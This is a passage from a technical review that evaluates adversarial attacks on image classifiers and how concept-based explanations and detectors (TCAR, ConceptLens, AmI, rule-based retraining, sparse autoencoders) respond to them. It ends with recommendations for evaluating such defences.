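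Across the three models and three collections, the error rose only 14 to 44% as much when the class was held fixed as when it could change. With a fixed class, doubling the number of steps from five to ten made almost no difference. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the class limiting how far the concepts can change. Another possible explanation is that their search could not get past the class boundary. A search that made changes to which the class is insensitive, such as swapping yellow for red, might have raised the error further.

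Peng and colleagues also ran ordinary untargeted attacks on the class. Five attack steps reduced one model's accuracy on unseen animals from 68.0% to zero. They don't report the concept errors for these attacks, so the study doesn't show how far the concepts move when the attacker cares only about the class.

### Training the last layer to require larger shifts

A developer might try to make the smallest shift larger, so that an attack on the class would at least change the concepts noticeably. Sridhar's defence adds a term to the training loss that rewards large shifts. The table shows the results for increasing weights on this term.

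| Weight of the added term | Accuracy | Average smallest shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72.2% | 0.46 |
| 0.004 | 77.3% | 0.58 |
| 0.083 | 70.2% | 14.3 |
| 0.100 | 61.6% | 4,250 |
| 1.000 | 46.0% | 36.8 million |

Sridhar's summary combines two of these rows. It reports a rise from 0.46 to over 4,200 with an accuracy loss of 2.2%, but the setting that reached 4,250 lost more than 10 points. The setting that lost about 2 points had a shift of 14.3, and its accuracy was still 7 points below that of the best model in the table.

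The large shifts are also impossible. With 312 readouts between 0 and 1, two lists of concepts can be at most √312, or about 17.7, apart. If moving from one species to another takes a larger shift, no image can make the second species outscore the first, so the model can never output the second. This would fit the falling accuracy. A shift of 14.3 is possible but would require changing more than 200 of the 312 attributes. The model still told species apart with 70% accuracy, so much smaller differences between ordinary birds must often have been enough to change its output. The average is therefore a poor guide to a typical attack, and a few extreme pairs of species may account for most of it.

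Sridhar also argues that a larger shift in the concepts requires a larger change to the pixels. If a pixel change of length 1 can shift the concepts by at most L, a shift of length r needs a pixel change of at least r / L. This is correct, but r / L is only a lower limit, and training can raise L along with the shift. Experiments with altered images would be better evidence. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) reports that bottlenecks make models more robust to adversarial geometric changes but more vulnerable to attacks on the concepts.

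### Scores for a whole class

All of these results concern single images. A score for a whole class can behave differently, as an experiment in *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates. The paper represents a concept by a region of a layer's activations instead of a direction, because the concept's examples may form separate clusters. For instance, tigers and zebras both have stripes, but their activations may lie far apart. The paper's TCAR score for a class and a concept is the fraction of the class's images whose activations fall in the concept's region.

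Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the scores on handwritten digits with four concepts: loop, vertical line, horizontal line and curvature. On clean images, the correlation between the scores and the true share of images with each concept was 0.99. It fell to 0.97 when half of the test images were attacked and to 0.90 when all were. They conclude that the explanations are robust to adversarial changes in this setting.

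Part of the reason may be that some attacks failed. They were untargeted and could change each pixel by at most 0.1, a third of what Zheng and colleagues allowed on digits. Crabbé and van der Schaar don't report how many of the attacks changed the output.

The dataset also makes it easy for concepts to stay the same when the class changes. The study labels 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9 as having a loop, curvature and no vertical line. An attack that turns a 6 into an 8 could therefore leave all three concepts unchanged, and they would still fully match the new class. The same is true of attacks among 1, 4 and 7.

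Grouping the images by true label doesn't inflate the result. If Crabbé and van der Schaar had grouped them by the network's output, the correlation would also have been high for concepts that had completely followed the attack, because those concepts would have matched the output class. With the images grouped by true label, TCAR uses neither the network's output nor any class score, so it measures a concept's presence rather than its importance and needn't follow the target class.

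Averaging is the most serious problem. Correlation does not change when all the scores shrink toward the middle. If every score of 1 fell to 0.6 and every score of 0 rose to 0.4, the correlation would still be perfect. A simplified example without horizontal lines shows how much this can hide. Of the ten digits, five have a loop, seven have curvature and three have a vertical line. Suppose the scores were perfect on clean images, and 60% of the attacked images of every digit took on all three concepts of some other digit, chosen at random. The correlation would still be 0.89, almost the same as the reported 0.90. The class-wide result is therefore compatible with most attacked digits either keeping or losing their concepts.

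## Tests that separate true-class evidence from attack-induced features

Separation means working out which concepts come from what the image shows and which come from the attacker's change, using only the attacked image and the model. Detection, an easier task, means deciding whether the image was attacked.

In the lemon example, the attacked readouts for oval, sphere, yellow and red are (0.3, 0.9, 0.8, 0.4). A detector only has to output "attacked", but a method that separates true-class evidence from attack-induced features has to approximately recover the clean readouts, (0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1). It has to attribute most of the sphere readout to the attack and detect that much of the oval readout is missing. Recovering the true class would help but wouldn't be enough, because a green lemon should still get a low readout for yellow.

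A detector needn't use concepts. *FeatureLens* (2025), for example, relies mainly on frequency and gradient cues in the image. To separate true-class evidence from attack-induced features, a test needs information beyond one layer's activations, such as the image itself (for grounding) or readouts from earlier layers. Most other published tests are detectors, but some use signals that might help with separation.

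### Heatmaps as detectors

In *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020) assume that a heatmap marks the main object on a clean image but may mark another area on an attacked one. They draw the Grad-CAM map for the class the network outputs, lay it over the image at a chosen strength, and run the network again. If the output changes, they treat the image as attacked. The test needs no attacked examples and no change to the network.

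They also combined the heatmap with simple changes to the whole image, such as subtracting its average brightness. The table shows how many ImageNet photographs some of these versions flagged using the ResNet50 network. The one-step attack is untargeted, and Carlini and Wagner's is targeted.

| Change before the second run | Clean images flagged | One-step attack flagged | Carlini and Wagner's attack flagged |
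|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap, strength 0.1 | 14.8% | 22.2% | 27.2% |
| Heatmap, strength 0.5 | 76.3% | 83.3% | 77.2% |
| Brightness only | 7.4% | 88.2% | 68.5% |
| Brightness and heatmap, strength 0.1 | 6.4% | 89.2% | 72.8% |

The strong heatmap flags clean images almost as often as attacked ones, so a flag is very weak evidence of an attack. The versions with the brightness change work much better, but the heatmap adds only 1 to 4 points to their detection rates. When Ye and colleagues swapped the red and blue channels instead, adding a faint heatmap lowered both detection rates on a second network.

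Many changes to an image can break a finely tuned attack, so these results don't show that the position of the heatmap matters. Overlaying each image with a heatmap from a different photograph would test that. The starting assumption is also doubtful, because on many attacked images the heatmap stays on the object. Even a perfect detector of this kind couldn't separate concepts, since a heatmap shows only a location. Subtracting one class's heatmap from another's has the same limit.

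Another approach uses the whole explanation to detect attacks. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) calculates how much each input feature contributes to a prediction about network traffic, then passes these contributions to a second model that distinguishes clean traffic from attacked traffic. An unusual set of contributions may reveal an attack, but the method doesn't divide any one contribution into a genuine part and a part caused by the attack.

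*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) comes closer to separation when the attacker can change only a few features, for instance a few words of a text. The classifier takes a vote among predictions made from many groups of features. A changed feature can affect only the groups that contain it, so any votes the new label gains must come from groups with changed features. The paper uses this to prove a minimum r for the overlap

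|changed features ∩ top e features| ≥ r,

where the top e features are those the explanation ranks highest and the attacker has changed at most T features. When r is above zero, the explanation is certain to include part of the attack. The guarantee covers input features, not concepts, and it can't help when an attack changes every pixel slightly.

### Concepts from a second model

Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings?*, read the concepts from a separate vision-language model. Their tool, ConceptLens, gives this model the image and a sentence such as "this is an image of a bird", where "bird" is the class the attack produced. It records how well the sentence matches the image, how confidently the model can fill in a missing word, and which parts of the image it attends to for each word. From clean images, Chang and colleagues calculate the mean μ and the covariance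 Σ of these numbers. They then flag a new image with numbers z if its distance from the clean images,

D = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)),

is too large. The detector needs clean images and class names, but no attacked images and no access to the inside of the classifier.

On CIFAR-10, with false positive rates of at most 1.5%, ConceptLens detected 93% of images attacked by projected gradient descent with a budget of 8 out of 255, and all of them with a budget of 16. It detected only 66% of Carlini and Wagner's attacks and 52.5% of those by DeepFool, another method that searches for a very small change. (The DeepFool results for handwritten digits are exactly the same as those for CIFAR-10, which may be a copying error.)

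This pattern is surprising if the detector works by detecting a mismatch between the picture and its label, because smaller attacks leave the true class more clearly visible and so should be easier to detect. Perhaps much of the signal comes from the noise in the image, which disturbs the second model too. To the extent that the detector does respond to a mismatch, it should also flag mistakes that involve no attacker.

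Chang and colleagues also compared the distributions of concept scores on clean and attacked images. When a one-step attack changed "airplane" to "bird", the scores for the word "airplane" shifted slightly, while those for "body" and "sky" shifted much more. They conclude that the classifier relies heavily on "body" and "sky" to recognize airplanes. But the scores come from the second model, so they measure the attack's effect on that model. The classifier may rely on something else.

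A second model could still help separate true-class evidence from attack-induced features. If the attack hardly affects the second model, its concepts are an estimate of what the image shows, and a concept found only in the classifier may be attack-induced. This form of grounding fails if the second model makes mistakes or the attack transfers to it.

Chang and colleagues argue, without testing it, that an attacker who knows about ConceptLens would either fail or need prohibitive resources. One of their reasons is that they don't intend to release the tool publicly. Another is that the boundary between accepted and flagged images isn't smooth, but their formula for D describes an ellipsoid, which has a smooth boundary.

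### Attributes that don't support the output

In *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) present AmI, a method for face-recognition networks that looks for a mismatch inside the attacked network. They reason that the network identifies the person in a clean photograph largely from attributes people can see, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. An attack hardly changes these attributes, so they conclude that the wrong identity must come from other neurons.

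One method uses two tests to find the neurons for "nose". The first replaces the nose in a photograph with other people's noses and keeps the neurons whose activations change more than the median for their layer. The second copies the original nose onto other faces and keeps the neurons whose activations change no more than the median. Neurons that pass both tests count as nose neurons. The method needs only ten photographs, but people have to label the parts of the face.

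AmI then makes a second copy of the network that strengthens the attribute neurons and weakens the others. The new activation of an attribute neuron is

v′ = 1.15 · v + (1 − exp(−(v − min) / (β · σ))) · v,

where v is the old activation, σ measures how much the attribute neurons in the layer vary, and a smaller β gives a stronger boost. If the two copies of the network name different people, AmI flags the image.

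Tao and colleagues report that AmI detected 94% of attacked images, averaged over seven kinds of attack, and wrongly flagged 9.91% of clean ones. This false-alarm rate would be a problem where attacks are rare. If one image in 1,000 were attacked, AmI would flag about 100 images, and about 99 of those would be clean.

The attributes may also matter less than the reasoning suggests. AmI detected only 8 to 19% of attacks that used a visible patch or patterned glasses when it just strengthened the attribute neurons, but 71 to 97% when it just weakened the other neurons. Either step alone worked well against Carlini and Wagner's attacks. The weakening step also crops and resizes some of the activations, so AmI, like the brightness change in the heatmap test, may partly be detecting that attacked outputs are easy to disturb.

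Carlini (2019) concludes in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?* that the defence is not robust. He ignored the defence and ran an ordinary attack on the original network toward a random wrong identity. He then checked whether AmI's second copy of the network gave the same wrong identity, and tried again if it didn't. This always succeeded eventually, after a median of 25 attempts, so AmI detected none of the final images.

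Carlini's result is compatible with a high detection rate for single attempts. If every attempt has the same chance p of getting through, a median of 25 attempts means that (1 − p)²⁵ is about 0.5, so p is about 2.7%. AmI would then have detected about 97% of the attempts, but an attacker who will accept any wrong identity can keep trying. An attacker who needs one particular identity has fewer chances this way, though Carlini expects an attack designed around AmI to be much more efficient.

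Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, got detection rates between 19 and 66% with the published setting, β = 60, and couldn't reproduce the published rates. They matched those rates only by tuning β for each attack, using values from 8 to 19, which requires knowing the attack in advance.

They also suggest that a low β answers Carlini's criticism, because with β = 5 AmI detected every image that fooled the network. The table shows their counts for images produced with Carlini's code, many of which did not fool the network.

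| Original network | Second copy | Flagged? | β = 60 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | No | 4,241 | 437 |
| Right | Wrong | Yes | 10 | 4,948 |
| Wrong | Right | Yes | 4 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | Yes | 6 | 1,320 |
| Wrong | Wrong in the same way | No | 3 | 0 |

With β = 5, AmI caught all 1,320 successful attacks by flagging nearly every image, including 92% of those the network had classified correctly. In each attack, the second copy of the network classified the image as someone other than the true person or the attacker's target, so AmI never recovered the correct identity or its attributes.

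### Rules linking concepts to classes

A test can also use knowledge about which concepts belong to which class. Dankworth and Schwalbe (2025), in *Attack logics, not outputs*, work with rules such as

red and octagonal → stop sign.

They propose attaching linear probes for the concepts to a trained network and using fuzzy logic to score the rule's truth from 0 to 1. In one version, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and a rule's truth is the larger of the right side's value and 1 minus the left side's value. If the probes give 0.9 for red and 0.8 for octagonal, the left side is 0.8. If the network then gives "stop sign" a probability of 0.1, the rule's truth is max(1 − 0.8, 0.1) = 0.2.

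Such a low value could help separate true-class evidence from attack-induced features, because it shows that concepts of the true class are still present although the output has changed. But many attacks change the concepts too. For the attacked lemon, the left side of the rule "oval and yellow → lemon" has a truth value of only 0.3, so the whole rule's truth value is at least 0.7 even though the output is "tomato". Dankworth and Schwalbe likewise expect that ordinary attacks may remove "red" to remove "stop sign".

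Their main proposal is to search for small changes to an image that break a rule, then retrain the network on the changed images. Some of these changes leave the predicted class unchanged. For example, an attack on the rule "not octagonal → not a stop sign" can remove the octagonal readout while the output remains "stop sign".

The proposal came without experiments. Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues (2026) supply them in a longer paper, also called *Attack logics, not outputs*. They retrained five networks and then attacked them with projected gradient descent. The table shows the results for traffic signs as F1 scores, which measure accuracy from 0 to 1. For the control in the last column, they retrained the networks on changes that made the rules more true.

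| Network | No retraining | Ordinary adversarial training | Rule violations | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 0.057 | 0.906 | 0.822 | 0.822 |
| M3 | 0.114 | 0.935 | 0.788 | 0.849 |
| ResNet-8 | 0.003 | 0.667 | 0.664 | 0.609 |
| Vision transformer | 0.000 | 0.866 | 0.689 | 0.637 |
| VGG-16 | 0.000 | 0.943 | 0.938 | 0.909 |

Retraining on rule violations helped a lot, but ordinary adversarial training, which used the same kind of attack as the test, did better on every network. The control matched or beat the rule violations on two networks, so much of the benefit seems to come from training on altered images of any kind.

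Dankworth and colleagues also added a coloured rectangle to the traffic signs of each class to give the networks a possible shortcut. On unattacked images, retraining on rule violations then did slightly better than ordinary adversarial training for three networks and equally well for two. The largest gain, from 0.861 to 0.881, is smaller than the variation between training runs.

These scores measure class accuracy, so they don't show whether the concepts detected on an attacked image became more accurate. Dankworth and colleagues also measured how often the networks satisfied the rules, but they warn that a rule is automatically true when its left side is false, so a network that never detected "octagonal" would always satisfy the stop sign rule. They also kept the probes fixed while retraining the network, so a probe for "red" may no longer have measured red afterwards.

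### Sparse features

Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, combine a sparse autoencoder with concepts that people have chosen in advance. For each concept, it produces a score from 0 to 1 and a map of the concept's location, while other features capture whatever the concepts leave out. Ding and colleagues do report results on attacked images, but only for a one-step attack. Their detector uses entropy, which for one score s is

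H(s) = −s · log s − (1 − s) · log(1 − s).

Entropy is highest at a score of 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. It is expected to rise under an attack because the network becomes less certain about the concepts.

The detector's area under the curve, which is the chance that it ranks a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, ranged from 0.87 to 0.97 for two networks, each tested on faces and on ImageNet. For faces, average entropy in the chosen vision transformer layer rose from 0.223 to 0.379 under attack. The ImageNet results are harder to understand. In the ResNet18 layer that gave the 0.87, average entropy was 0.185 for clean images and 0.186 for attacked ones. Such a small difference could support a good detector only if entropy hardly varied between images. In two early layers of the transformer, entropy fell under attack.

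Entropy is also a poor signal for separation. When the attack on the lemon raises the sphere readout from 0.1 to 0.9, the readout's entropy doesn't change, because 0.9 indicates the sphere's presence with the same certainty as 0.1 indicated its absence. Ordinary mistakes also raise entropy, in some layers by more than attacks do. The location maps might be more useful, since one could check them against the image, but the detector uses only the scores.

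*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) looks for individual features that attacks tend to activate. It runs clean and attacked images through a vision-language model, ranks the sparse features by how much they differ between the two groups, and uses the top-ranked features as a detector. But a "sphere" feature that also activates on clean photographs of tomatoes and oranges would probably rank low, even if an attack had activated it on a photograph of a lemon. The method also needs attacked images to learn from, and a new kind of attack might activate other features.

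### What an evaluation should report

A normal-looking explanation doesn't show that the output is right. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* that an attacker who controls both the output and the explanation can make a wrong output look well supported.

Researchers who run the attack themselves have the clean image, so they can measure separation directly. If g(x) is the list of clean readouts and ĝ is the method's estimate of them from the attacked image alone, the error is

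‖ĝ − g(x)‖.

Returning the attacked readouts unchanged gives an error of 1.05 for the lemon, so a useful method must have a lower error. It should also leave the readouts for a photograph of a real tomato unchanged, because there the sphere comes from the image. A method could do well on typical lemons by guessing the true class and listing its usual concepts, so the test images should include unusual examples, such as green lemons.

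The report should give the concepts of both classes. If it lists only the target's concepts, a method that removes "sphere" but fails to restore "oval" will look better than it is. The clean-input control shows how much of each concept was present before the attack, which matters most for concepts the two classes share, such as "yellow" for lemons and bananas. The explanations of both class scores need the same control.

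If a method also works as a detector, its detection rate means little without the false positive rate at the same setting, which should be fixed across attacks. Ma and Ye rightly ask for both error rates, though their own result with β = 5 shows how misleading a detection rate can be. The clean test images should include some that the model misclassifies, to test whether the method can tell an attack from an ordinary mistake.

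Finally, the evaluation should include an attacker who knows the test. Attacks computed without regard to the test show only that ordinary attacks leave a trace. Carlini advises researchers to find out why an attack fails before they credit the defence. The attacker should try to make the method attribute "sphere" to the photograph of the lemon, and the researchers should report how much the image has to change for this to work.
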